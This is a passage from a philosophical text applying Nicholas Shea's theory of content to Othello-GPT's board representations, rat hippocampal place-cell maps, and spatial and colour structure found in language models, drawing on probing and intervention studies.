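Training can give a network a task, but what its states represent also depends on which correlations it uses to perform that task. These correlations are hard to identify in most networks. Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, is an exception. Each list determines a position on the board, which the model never receives as input. Researchers can therefore check whether the model keeps track of the position and whether its predictions depend on it.

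### A language model for a board game

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the middle. A move is legal only if the new disc traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model to predict the next move in games of Othello. Each move is one of 60 tokens, one for each square that starts out empty, so a game is a sequence of tokens such as C5, C6, D6. The model starts with random weights, learns by gradient descent, and gets no information about the rules, the colours of the discs or which squares are neighbours.

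One version learned from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Another version learned from far fewer games, played by expert humans, and 5.17 per cent of its top predictions were illegal.

There are far too many games for the model to have memorized them all. To check, Li and colleagues trained a copy without any games that began with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. The copy's error rate on games it had never seen was only 0.02 per cent.

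### Reading the position and changing it

A probe is a separate model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty from Othello-GPT's activations. The probes on the best layer were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for probes on the same layer of an untrained network.

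The untrained network is an important control because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. A short program can calculate the position from the list of moves, so a powerful probe might do this calculation itself instead of finding the position already encoded in the network.

This worry applies less to a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations. But the linear probes that Li and colleagues tried were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that these errors arose because the model encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The same pattern of activation therefore corresponds to a black disc on one turn and a white disc on the next, so a linear probe for black discs would have to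 reverse its weights after every move. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, accuracy in the best layer rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

A successful probe shows that the activations correlate with the position, but the model might ignore this information when it predicts a move. To find out, Li and colleagues used interventions, which are deliberate changes to a network's activations. They picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different state for it:

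x′ = x − α × ∂L/∂x

In this formula, x is the list of activations, L measures how far the probe's output is from the altered position, and α sets the size of the step. The method is again gradient descent, but it changes the activations instead of the weights.

Li and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the legal moves in the altered position. If that position had five legal moves, for example, they took the model's five most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves they left out. The intervention reduced the average number of these errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They also tested 1,000 altered positions that no legal game could reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

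Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a fixed list of numbers, such as the one for "mine", to the activations. When they switched a disc's owner, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, and when they erased a disc, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02. These results are strong evidence that the model's predictions depend on the encoded position.

Li and colleagues had to intervene on several consecutive layers. If they altered only one, the next could partly restore the square's original state, because the rest of the network still carried information about the actual moves.

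### What training stabilized

To apply Shea's theory, we first need a task function, an outcome that the model produces robustly and that training has stabilized. The training loss depends on which move came next, but in the synthetic games that move was chosen at random from the legal moves, so the best any model can do is spread its probability over them.

Suppose there are two legal moves, both equally likely. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69, whichever comes next. A model that gives each 0.4 and gives the remaining 0.2 to illegal moves has a loss of 0.92. Favouring the move that came next would also lower the loss, but only by luck, and Shea excludes accidental reinforcement. Predicting legal moves is therefore the outcome that training systematically stabilizes.

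The version trained on expert games has a task closer to predicting the moves that good players make, because experts don't choose at random among the legal moves. Li and colleagues found a matching difference inside the two models when they altered one square at a time. In the synthetic version, almost the only squares that affected the top prediction were those that made the move legal, while many other squares also affected it in the expert version.

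The outcome must also be robust. Consider two games that begin C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5. In both, Black's first move turns the white disc on D5 black, White's reply turns it white, and Black's second move turns it black again. Both games reach this position, with the rest of the board empty:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | empty | black | white |
| 5 | black | black | black |
| 6 | white | black | empty |

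White's only legal moves are now C4 and E6. A model that predicts these two moves after either opening produces the same outcome from different inputs. Othello-GPT's low error rate on new games suggests it does this for a great many openings.

The copy trained without games that began with C5 was never trained on C5, C6, D6, but it could have been trained on D6, C6, C5, which reaches the same position, and so learned which moves are legal there. Li and colleagues acknowledge that positions could recur in this way, although the lists of moves were new.

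Outside conditions affect Othello-GPT only through its input, as with an image classifier. If Shea's definition allows this for the classifier, it should also allow it for Othello-GPT.

### Position, move history or local rules

The activations that encode a square correlate with the state of that square and with the lists of moves that lead to that state. On Shea's theory, the correlation that determines content is the one that explains the model's success without relying on a further correlation. In the example, White can play C4 because a disc there would trap the black discs on C5 and D4. Correlations with the position explain the model's success here directly, while correlations with the move history explain it only if we add which discs those moves leave on the board. The position is therefore the better candidate for what the activations represent.

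The positions that no legal game could reach support the same conclusion. They have no legal move history, so it is hard to see which history the altered activations could represent, yet the model's predictions were almost always right for the altered positions.

The theory also gives a reason to prefer the content *the opponent's disc* to *black disc*. A legal move has to trap the opponent's discs, so if the activations are described as correlating with black discs, explaining the move also requires knowing whether Black is the opponent on that turn. Shea's condition therefore favors the description that made the linear probes work.

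A rival explanation of the model's success is that it has learned many local rules. One might be "after the opening C5, predict C4, C6 or E6". A model that used only rules like this, which go straight from moves to predictions, wouldn't need to represent a position. Another might be "if C4 is empty, D4 is the opponent's and E4 is mine, predict C4". This rule is just as narrow, but it works only if the model has states that track the three squares. So finding local rules inside the model doesn't show that it fails to represent the board. We also have to know what the rules take as input, and the interventions suggest that this is often the state of the squares.

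Shea also requires an account of how the parts work together as an algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues supply some of it. In the first layer, some parts of the attention mechanism take in only the current player's moves and others only the opponent's. After that layer's attention step, a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy. The model needs more layers to compute who owns each disc. The activations also encode which discs the latest move has turned over, and changing this encoding affects the model's predictions.

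In the second half of a game, the order of these steps is less clear. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the right legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete position. One possible reason is that, when the board is nearly full, it may be enough to know that a square is empty and what surrounds it. But changing the encoded position late in the game still changed the predictions in the expected way, with an average of 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model uses several methods side by side. If so, the encoded position explains only part of the model's success late in the game.

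### How much of the board the model represents

Later studies reach different conclusions about whether such models have a single, complete model of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, some much larger than Othello-GPT. After training on all the synthetic games, each predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When they had to generate two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent.

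Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's. The mapped activations were quite similar, with scores between 69 and 97 per cent for different pairs of models, and they regard this as stronger evidence of a board model than the earlier probes. That seems doubtful, because the scores compare the models with each other and not with the board, and models trained on the same lists might share a way of encoding lists. The compared models were also trained on only 20,000 games. When trained on that many synthetic games, the models still predicted illegal moves between 24 and 38 per cent of the time.

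Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) present evidence against a complete board model in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They gave every position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned models on a small number of examples. A model that relies on the position should give the same label to two games that reach the same position, like the two openings above, and often give different labels to games that reach different positions.

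Vafa and colleagues tested a model of the same general type as Othello-GPT. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. A version that had never learned to predict moves scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the model more likely to use the position on a new task. All the models they tested were also more likely to confuse two positions if the same moves were legal in both.

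When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. They conclude that the model often recovers just "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal. They also cite two research groups that in 2024 described models trained on Othello and on arithmetic as relying on "bags of heuristics", or collections of narrow rules.

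On Shea's theory, failure on a new task doesn't show that the model lacks contents, because its contents depend on the task it was trained on. It is more relevant that the model confuses positions with the same legal moves. States close to the output presumably represent legal moves, since the model has to predict them. States in the middle layers can still represent squares, but training to predict the next move does little to make the model accurate about a square that doesn't affect that move. The evidence therefore supports representations of individual squares better than it supports an accurate representation of the whole board.

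### Harding's three criteria

The Othello experiments fit a set of criteria that Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes for deciding what a language-processing network represents. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if:

- the pattern carries information about the property;
- the system uses that information to perform its task;
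- the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding imagines a model that misclassifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we need to know what it means for the model to represent a word as a verb, and whether correcting that representation would change the classification.

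Probes provide evidence about the first criterion. On theories that equate representing something with carrying information about it, this evidence already strongly supports the claim that the model represents the board, and Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT to illustrate the connection. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) emphasizes that probing alone cannot show that a model uses what a probe finds. Showing that requires interventions.

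The interventions on Othello-GPT also show what misrepresentation would be like. Suppose someone alters the activations so that they represent one of the current player's discs as the opponent's. The model then predicts moves that would be legal if the disc were the opponent's, and some of them are illegal on the actual board. The mistake about the disc explains which illegal moves the model predicts, just as the robot's mistake about its position explains where it stops.

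Not everyone thinks the third criterion is necessary. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for its own purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, and objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about representation less general. Shea would accept this loss of generality, because on his theory only a task can determine what counts as an error.

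Harding stipulates the task as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. She justifies this on the grounds that a machine learning model's task is easier to specify than a living thing's, because gradient descent optimizes an explicit objective. She adds that language models complicate this, since they go through several stages of training with different objectives and people then use them for tasks they weren't trained to do. For Othello-GPT, the natural task to stipulate is predicting legal moves, which is also the task that training stabilized.

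But a researcher could stipulate a task in which illegal moves score highest, and the model would fail at it almost every time. On Shea's theory, those results wouldn't be failures, because nothing in the model's history gave it that task.

Harding presents her criteria as building blocks that different theories can adapt, and she notes that she leaves several of Shea's conditions undeveloped. For example, she doesn't discuss what it means for information to play an unmediated role in explaining success. This condition matters a lot for Othello-GPT because the same activations carry information about the opponent's discs and, once we know whose turn it is, about black discs. An intervention that changes one changes the other, so we can't determine from her first two criteria which of these the activations represent.

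### Whether prediction alone can ground reference

Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) use it in *The Vector Grounding Problem* to argue that such training can be enough to make a model's states refer to something beyond language, at least in domains with fixed rules. On their general theory, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has been selected for doing so.

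Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is always to predict the next token, from any ultimate functions it serves by doing this. They argue that the most efficient way to reduce errors in predicting Othello moves is to learn the rules of the game, so training gives the model the ultimate function of predicting legal moves from the state of the game. Whether the model succeeds at this depends on discs and squares, which are not parts of language. In a later blog post, they describe this argument as more tentative than their argument from fine-tuning.

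One could object that the model still tracks nothing outside the text. The rules and the list of moves together determine the board position, whereas the level of the robot's position register doesn't guarantee where the robot is. The synthetic games also involved no discs, only a computer program that generated lists of moves.

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a related worry, that the rules of a game might be like the rules for "and" and "or", words whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other symbols. They reply that a game has its own world of pieces and positions, with rules that aren't rules of language. This is reasonable, since people can play the same game with real discs and never write anything down. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a text can still determine something that is separate from language.

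A representation can be about something that a text determines without being about the text. A list of prices determines their total, even if the total is not on the list. Someone who adds the prices in her head represents the total and can get it wrong. Similarly, Othello-GPT can be given the right list of moves and still misrepresent who owns a disc.

The objection does limit what the model's states can be about. Suppose two people play with real discs, and one of them writes down D6 after putting a disc on E3. A model that reads the record will represent D6 as occupied. On Shea's theory, the model has correctly represented the position that follows from the record. Its training compared its predictions only with written records, so it didn't favour states that match the discs on a table over states that match the record. The model's content is like the image classifier's *picture of a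 dog*, which can be correct when no dog is present.

The argument therefore works for positions in a game, if we count those as part of the world, but it doesn't show that the model represents any physical board. It is also hard to extend to ordinary writing, which seldom determines the facts it describes. A report that it rained in Lima yesterday may be false, and a model can still predict the report's next word correctly.

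## How a rat uses a map in its hippocampus

The robot, the sorting network and the Othello model all rely on correlations. Shea's theory also allows content to be based on a structural correspondence, such as the match between distances on a paper map and distances on the ground. His main example comes from the rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation.

### Place cells and the links between them

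A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when the animal is in one particular part of its surroundings. One cell might fire only when the rat is in the top right corner of a box, and another only when it is halfway down the left side. Together the cells indicate very accurately where the rat is. They would be useful even if they were not connected to each other. For example, a rat could learn to pull a lever whenever the cell for the top right corner is firing. It would then be using a correlation, as the charger-seeking robot does.

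A cell in the hippocampus that fires tends to set off the cells for nearby places, and this co-activation is what makes the cells resemble a map. The cells themselves aren't arranged the way the places are. Rats could build up the links between cells by moving around, because walking from one place to the next makes the cells for those places fire one after the other.

The links show up when the rat rests or sleeps and the cells stop tracking its current position. In 1994, Matt Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that pairs of cells for adjacent places that were active together while a rat explored were active together again while it slept. Follow-up studies found that the timing also matched and that strings of cells fired in sequence (Simons Foundation, *Hippocampal Replay*, 2021). Neuroscientists call this replay. Some use "preplay" for a sequence that matches a route the animal is about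 to take.

Shea supposes that rats use these sequences to plan. Before setting off, the rat runs through several sequences that lead to a place where it has found food, then follows the route with the shortest sequence. He presents this as a simplification, since the search probably spreads across all the cells at once.

### Why correspondences are cheap

Shea defines structural correspondence as follows. There is a structural correspondence between a relation V on some vehicles and a relation H on some things in the world if and only if there is a function f that maps the vehicles onto the things and, for every pair of vehicles vᵢ and vⱼ,

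V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

V holds between two vehicles exactly when H holds between the things they map to. Two vehicles can map to the same thing, so a system may have more than one cell for a single place.

This condition is far too easy to satisfy. Suppose four macaques are ranked from highest to lowest, and each is paired with a different pebble. We can say that one pebble "outranks" another when its macaque outranks the other's. The pebbles' ranking then corresponds perfectly to the macaques'. There are 24 ways to pair them, and each gives a different ranking of the pebbles that corresponds equally well. If correspondence were enough for content, any four objects would represent the social order of any four monkeys.

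Shea's example is the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, a parade ground in London, which correspond under some mapping to the towns, mountains and rivers of India. Nobody could have used the pebbles to work out distances in India, so the British went to great trouble to survey it. Their map was useful because people can easily see how far apart two points on paper are, and because distances on the ground mattered to the colonial government.

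These two advantages of the map become Shea's two limits. A structural correspondence is *exploitable* by a system if:

- processing in the system is systematically sensitive to V, the relation among the vehicles;
- H and the things it relates are significant to the system, given its task functions (the outcomes it produces robustly and has been shaped or designed to produce).

Processing in the hippocampus is sensitive to which place cells activate which others, but not to the colour of the cells. This sensitivity is systematic if the relation has the same kind of effect wherever it holds. For example, if a short delay between one pair of cells counts as a short step along a route, a short delay between any other pair must count as a short step too.

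V must also exist independently of how later processing reacts to the vehicles. Shea makes this point against the psychologist Randy Gallistel, who bases content on a similar idea but allows an "interpretive code" to create the correspondence. For example, a system could use a look-up table that assigns a separate response to each symbol. One could define relations among the symbols from those responses, but the system would not use these relations to decide what to do.

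A system might not use an exploitable correspondence. An *unmediated explanatory* (UE) structural correspondence is an exploitable one that helps to explain, without relying on a further correspondence, how the system performs its task functions. The explanation must show how the vehicles and the relation between them carry out an algorithm. When these conditions hold, the relation V between two vehicles represents the relation H between the corresponding things. In the rat, the co-activation of two place cells represents that the corresponding places are close together.

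The "unmediated" condition rules out brightness here, as it did for the robot. The delays between cells would still represent distances even if they matched differences in brightness more closely.

### Four places and two routes

Shea gives no figures, but a small maze with invented ones illustrates the correspondence. A rat at A can reach food at D through either B or C. Every corridor is 1 metre long except the one between C and D, which is 2 metres. If a corridor joins two places, the place cell for each sets off the cell for the other after 10 milliseconds per metre of corridor. If no corridor joins them, neither cell sets off the other directly.

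| | Length | Delay, correspondence intact | Delay, link between B and D weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 m | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| B to D | 1 m | 10 ms | 40 ms |
| A to C | 1 m | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| C to D | 2 m | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Whole route through B | 2 m | 20 ms | 50 ms |
| Whole route through C | 3 m | 30 ms | 30 ms |
| Route the rat takes | | through B | through C |

With the correspondence intact, the sequence through B finishes first and the rat walks 2 metres. When the link between the cells for B and D weakens, the sequence through C finishes first and the rat walks 3 metres. All four cells still fire in the right places, so the rat is right about where it is, and it still reaches the food. But it is wrong about a relation between two places, because the delay of 40 milliseconds represents the corridor between B and D as 4 metres long. This error explains why the rat takes the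 longer route.

The correspondence can also fail because the world changes. If an experimenter blocks the corridor between B and D overnight, the delays don't change, and in the morning the rat runs to B and finds the corridor blocked.

Small errors may not change which route the rat takes. It would still take the shorter one if the delay between B and D rose to any value under 20 milliseconds. Shea therefore requires only that the correspondence hold approximately on the occasions that explain the rat's success. An exact match between two relations that both meet his limits would almost never occur in a real brain.

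### Whether replay chooses the route

The best-known evidence that rats plan with these sequences comes from Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*. They trained four rats in an arena 2 metres square with 36 wells in the floor. A rat had to find liquid chocolate in a randomly chosen well, and could then find more in a "home" well, which changed only from day to day. The random wells never repeated in the first 19 trials of each day, so each of those trips home was a new combination of start and goal.

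Pfeiffer and Foster recorded from up to 250 neurons at once and used the firing to work out which places the cells were indicating. While the rats were still, they found 2,028 brief events in which the cells traced a path across the arena. These events lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimetres and 2 metres. When a rat was away from home, the traced paths ended at the home well more often than at any other well. They also matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken. This was true even in the first 19 trials, and when the rat was about to go somewhere other than home.

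These results fit Shea's account, but they don't show that the sequences determine where the rat goes, because the experimenters only recorded them. They also don't show that a rat compares routes by length. The arena had no barriers, so a rat could head straight for the goal, and Pfeiffer and Foster left open whether the sequences could find the best path around obstacles. According to *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze*, a later experiment by Widloski and Foster found that replay followed the layout of a maze and adapted when the layout changed. This suggests that the links track how far the rat has to walk, since links that tracked straight-line distance would join places on opposite sides of a thin wall.

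Recent work has made the planning interpretation less secure. *Awake replay* (2025), a review of rodent research, finds "only marginal evidence" that replay in waking animals guides their immediate decisions. It favours the view that replay helps other parts of the brain learn for later and marks memories to be strengthened during sleep. *The hippocampus as a generative model* cites an experiment in which replay was unrelated to the animal's next choice and tended to represent places that had once been rewarding or that the animal had not visited lately.

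Part of Pfeiffer and Foster's result also has a simpler explanation. Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025), in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, found that for 3 seconds after a rat stops, replay avoids the path it just took. In their model, this happens because neurons that have recently fired are fatigued. Replay could therefore resemble the future path more than the past one without any planning. An earlier version of the study, *Self-avoidance dominates the selection of hippocampal replay* (2024), reports that when the past and future paths overlap, early replay avoids both. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rat is rehearsing the route it is about to take.

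Fatigue alone doesn't explain why so many sequences ended at the home well. But *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro, 2026) presents a model that accounts for many effects of reward on replay without planning or estimating the value of actions. The model associates experiences with their contexts, and learns these associations faster when an experience is rewarding or new. It also generates sequences for routes the animal has never taken.

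The best recent evidence for planning comes from a different kind of sequence, the rapid "sweeps" of place-cell firing that occur several times a second while a rat moves. They usually run from the rat's position to places ahead. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, analysed 137,651 sweeps from five rats in a maze of raised platforms, where the rats often had to move or face away from the goal. The sweeps tended to point towards the goal anyway, and did so more consistently before correct choices than before incorrect ones. A set of 537 replay events, recorded while the rats were still, also pointed towards the goal.

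This supports a role for place cells in navigation, but not yet the algorithm Shea describes. Yu and colleagues reproduce the sweeps with a model that receives the goal's direction as an input. If the brain works like the model, the rat already has the goal's direction from another source and doesn't have to discover it by comparing the lengths of sequences.

Shea's conclusion about content could hold even if replay never chooses the next route. Suppose that replay instead spreads the value of the food backwards from D, and that the value halves with every 10 milliseconds of delay. B then gets half the value of D, and C gets a quarter. A rat that is later at A and heads for the more valuable neighbour will go through B. The delays still correspond to the same distances and still explain why the rat takes the short route, although they had their effect before the rat chose. Shea mentions models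 in which a signal of value spreads through the place cells. If replay only preserves memories and has no effect on which way the rat goes, the correspondence would not explain the rat's choice of route, and Shea's argument would fail for this task.

Camp's *Organization and Structure in the Service of Systematicity* (2021) discusses Shea's claim that co-activation, not the mere set of place cells, makes a map. In his reply, Shea credits Camp with distinguishing three ways a brain could use place cells, and agrees that we need to know more before concluding that the rat's cells amount to a map.

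### Correspondences that nothing uses

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and each call represents a predator because it correlates with that predator. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes. One can define a relation that orders the calls in the same way, from eagle to leopard to snake, and it corresponds exactly to the relation *higher than* among the predators. But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds without comparing it with the other calls, so the relation among the calls doesn't represent anything.

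The honeybee dance is a less obvious case, because the correspondence between longer waggles and more distant nectar exists in nature and has real benefits. A bee can respond correctly to a dance for a distance that no bee has danced before, and a slightly inaccurate dance still sends bees to roughly the right place. Shea calls such a system of signs organized, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. But each bee acts on a single dance, so the relation between dances doesn't affect its decision. If bees watched two dances, compared the waggles and chose the nearer nectar, they would be using the correspondence.

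The philosopher Corey Maley rejects this distinction. He argues that analogue representation, in which a system of signs varies in step with what it represents, does not differ in kind from structural representation. Fintan Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, replies that a relation between vehicles represents something only if some operation acts on that relation. This seems right for Shea's purposes. The pattern across all the bee's possible dances helps explain why the system as a whole works well, but the bee uses only a single dance to guide any one flight.

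The philosopher Robert Cummins imagined a driverless car that does use a correspondence. A card with a slot in it runs through the car, pulled along by cogs on the rear axle as the car moves. A pin in the slot steers the front wheels, so the car turns right where the slot veers right. If the slot's shape corresponds to that of a winding track, the car can follow the track without touching the sides, although it has no sensors to detect them.

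Suppose each centimetre of card corresponds to a metre of track, and the track bends 12 metres from the start. The car sets off from the 5-metre mark with its pin 5 centimetres along the card. After 7 metres the cogs have pulled the card 7 centimetres, so the pin is at 12 centimetres, where the slot bends. If the wheels spin in place on a wet patch for a metre's worth of turning, the pin reaches the bend in the slot early and the car turns too soon.

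To give the car a task, Shea supposes that a designer built it to reach the end of the track and that a mechanism sets the pin to match wherever the car starts. The car then relies on two correlations, one between the pin's first position and the starting point, and another between the turning of the cogs and the distance travelled. For these correlations to produce the correct steering, distances along the card must also correspond to distances along the track. If the car instead constantly detected its location and set the pin to match, it could steer from the same card without using that correspondence.

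The relations can also be non-spatial. In an experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues that Shea describes, people learned to change one silhouette of a bird into another by adjusting the lengths of its legs and neck. The more two birds differed in these lengths, the more the patterns of brain activity for them differed. This match alone does not show that the brain uses it, but the task requires people to take account of how different two birds are, so Shea thinks it likely that they rely on the distance between the patterns.

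### More than a set of correlations

Rats learn the links between place cells by moving around, so a short delay between two cells firing makes it more probable that their places are close together. One might therefore object that correlational information is enough to explain the rat's case too. Shea agrees that most structural correspondences carry correlational information of this kind, but he gives several arguments that there is more to them.

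A system can use a relation between representations as a correlate of something without representing any relation between the things represented. For example, when both eyes focus on an object, the brain can estimate its distance from the difference between the directions of the two eyes. Suppose firing rates a and b represent those directions. The difference between a and b correlates with the object's distance and represents it. But the object's distance is not a relation between the two eye directions, so this is not a structural representation. The brain often takes the difference between two states, but it is a special case when that difference represents a relation between the things the states represent.

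Shea also imagines adding a new place cell that has the usual links to other cells but has never fired in response to the rat's location. The new cell would represent a place because of its links, even without any correlation between the cell and the rat's presence there. Similarly, an unlabelled dot on a map represents a spot by its distance from London and other labelled points.

Finally, Shea argues that a correspondence could be useful without any correlation. An ant might by chance trace a figure in the sand that looks like Winston Churchill, and someone could use it to compare the length of Churchill's nose with the distance between his eyes. A cycle of ten stages that arose spontaneously in the brain might happen to match ten stages in a plant's life, and an animal might come to use the cycle to estimate how long each of the plant's stages lasts.

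This last argument is weaker once the animal has been using the cycle for a while. If feedback has preserved the cycle's use because the timings matched, then a cycle in use is more likely to match, which is a correlation. The case therefore shows that correspondence can precede correlation, but not that the two remain separate. More broadly, Artiga (2026) argues that on any interpretation it is unclear whether structural representation can play the role that recent theories give it. Still, the new place cell is a good reason to distinguish correspondence from correlation, because the cell's content depends on its links to other cells.

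In the rat, the two kinds of content also make each other more precise. If we knew the delays between the cells in the four-place maze but not where each cell fires, there would be 24 ways to pair the four cells with the four places. Only two would match every delay to a corridor of the right length: the correct one, and one that swaps A with B and C with D. We could tell which of the two is correct from the cells' firing as the rat walks around, because the cell for A fires when the rat is at A. But that firing doesn't indicate how far apart the places are, which the rat needs to know to choose between routes.

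## Whether language models use the maps found inside them

In text-only language models, researchers have found patterns of activation whose arrangement matches that of cities on the globe or colours in human vision. Iwan Williams's *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies Shea's theory to these findings. On that theory, a match with the world gives the activations content only if the model uses the match to perform its task.

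### An octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument that a model trained only on text cannot connect words with the things they refer to. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it breaks the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Its replies sound sensible, but when A mentions coconuts, the octopus has no way to connect the word with coconuts. Bender and Koller think that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

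Their argument is about understanding words, but Williams points out that it raises a similar problem for internal states. If the octopus has only ever dealt with signals, it is hard to see how anything inside it could be about coconuts.

Some philosophers reply that a word can refer to a thing because of where the speaker got the word. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), this view lets people refer to things they know little about or are mistaken about, and a model might inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text. But that would tell us what the model's words refer to, not what its activations represent. Another reply is that the model's states correlate with the word "coconut", which correlates with coconuts. Williams doubts that the word correlates with coconuts well enough, because people often write about things that are absent,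 long gone or imaginary.

Structural correspondence looks more promising, because a dot on a map can stand for a place without any causal contact with it. The arrangement of the octopus's inner states might match that of the things on A's island. But Shea's theory requires the match to help the octopus do its task, and its only task seems to be sending signals.

### Colours, places and dates

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) looked for a match between how language models represent colours and how colours look to people. They used a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples to place 18 common colour words in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space where colours that look more different to people are farther apart. They then ran sentences such as "the skirt is red" through three language models and measured how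 similar the activations were for each pair of colour words.

To compare the two sets of similarities, they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (comparisons in the same order − comparisons in the opposite order) / all comparisons

If red is more like orange than like blue in both spaces, for example, the order matches. For BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words, the best layer had a τ of 0.24 on sentences with a fixed pattern. Leaving ties aside, this means the order matched about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The match is modest, but it disappeared when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours' positions.

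Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found a much closer match for places. They trained only probes, using existing models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families that nobody had deliberately taught a map. Williams mistakenly writes that they trained language models on a tailored dataset.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran 39,585 place names through each model and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations on the last token of each name. They scored the predictions with R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Probes on the largest Llama-2 model scored 0.91 on places left out of their training data. They scored 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

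A probe's high score doesn't guarantee that the model contains a map. Suppose a model has one feature for being in France and another for being in Poland, with no spatial relation between them. A probe could learn to output latitude 47 for the first and 52 for the second. It would place every French town near the middle of France and score quite well, even though it learned where the countries are from its training coordinates rather than from the model.

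To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when they trained the probe, then tested it on that country. For the largest model, the probe put an average of 16 per cent of places closer to a given place's true location than it put that place itself, compared with 7 per cent when the training included the country. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but the wrong position. They call this "weak evidence" that the model has spatial features of its own, because it might instead have features for larger regions that cross national borders.

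### Two questions about use

Williams divides Shea's requirement of use into two questions. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether the relation among the activations affects later processing. The second, success relevance, is whether the model does better at its tasks when that relation matches the world more closely.

A system could pass the first test and fail the second. Williams imagines that the distances between patterns of firing in a frog's brain match, by chance, the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's brain might well respond to the distances between the patterns, but their match with the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

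*Representation in large language models* denies that representation has to be tied to success. Someone who reads a map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, but the map is still a map of Toronto. However, a paper map gets its content from the people who made it, and a pattern of activation has no mapmaker. Something else must determine whether the pattern represents cities or just the words for them, and Shea uses success to do this.

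### From a country to its capital

Williams's main evidence for causal sensitivity comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They studied how GPT2-Medium, a small model with 24 layers, names capital cities. Each layer of such a model adds a list of numbers to a running list, which eventually determines the next word:

new list = old list + what the layer adds

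Merullo and colleagues converted the running list into a prediction at every layer, as if the model had stopped there. When they gave the model France and Paris as an example and then asked for the capital of Poland, the leading prediction was "Poland" up to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19.

They then used the list that layer 19 had added on other countries. The new inputs were nonsense, such as the words "table mug free China" repeated several times, so nothing in them suggested a capital. For China, adding the list made "Beijing" the top prediction. It was as if the same step always led from a country to its capital. If France were at (1, 2) and Paris at (4, 3), the step would be (3, 1), which would also lead from Poland at (2, 5) to Warsaw at (5, 6).

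The step doesn't always work. Across 248 countries and territories, the right capital rose from about 10th to about 3rd place on average, and became the top prediction in 21.3 per cent of cases. The step had no real effect in about 37 per cent of cases. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model had never formed a strong link between some countries and their capitals, perhaps because texts seldom mention them. Occasionally the step produced a wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The effect on capitals was weaker in GPT-J, a larger model.

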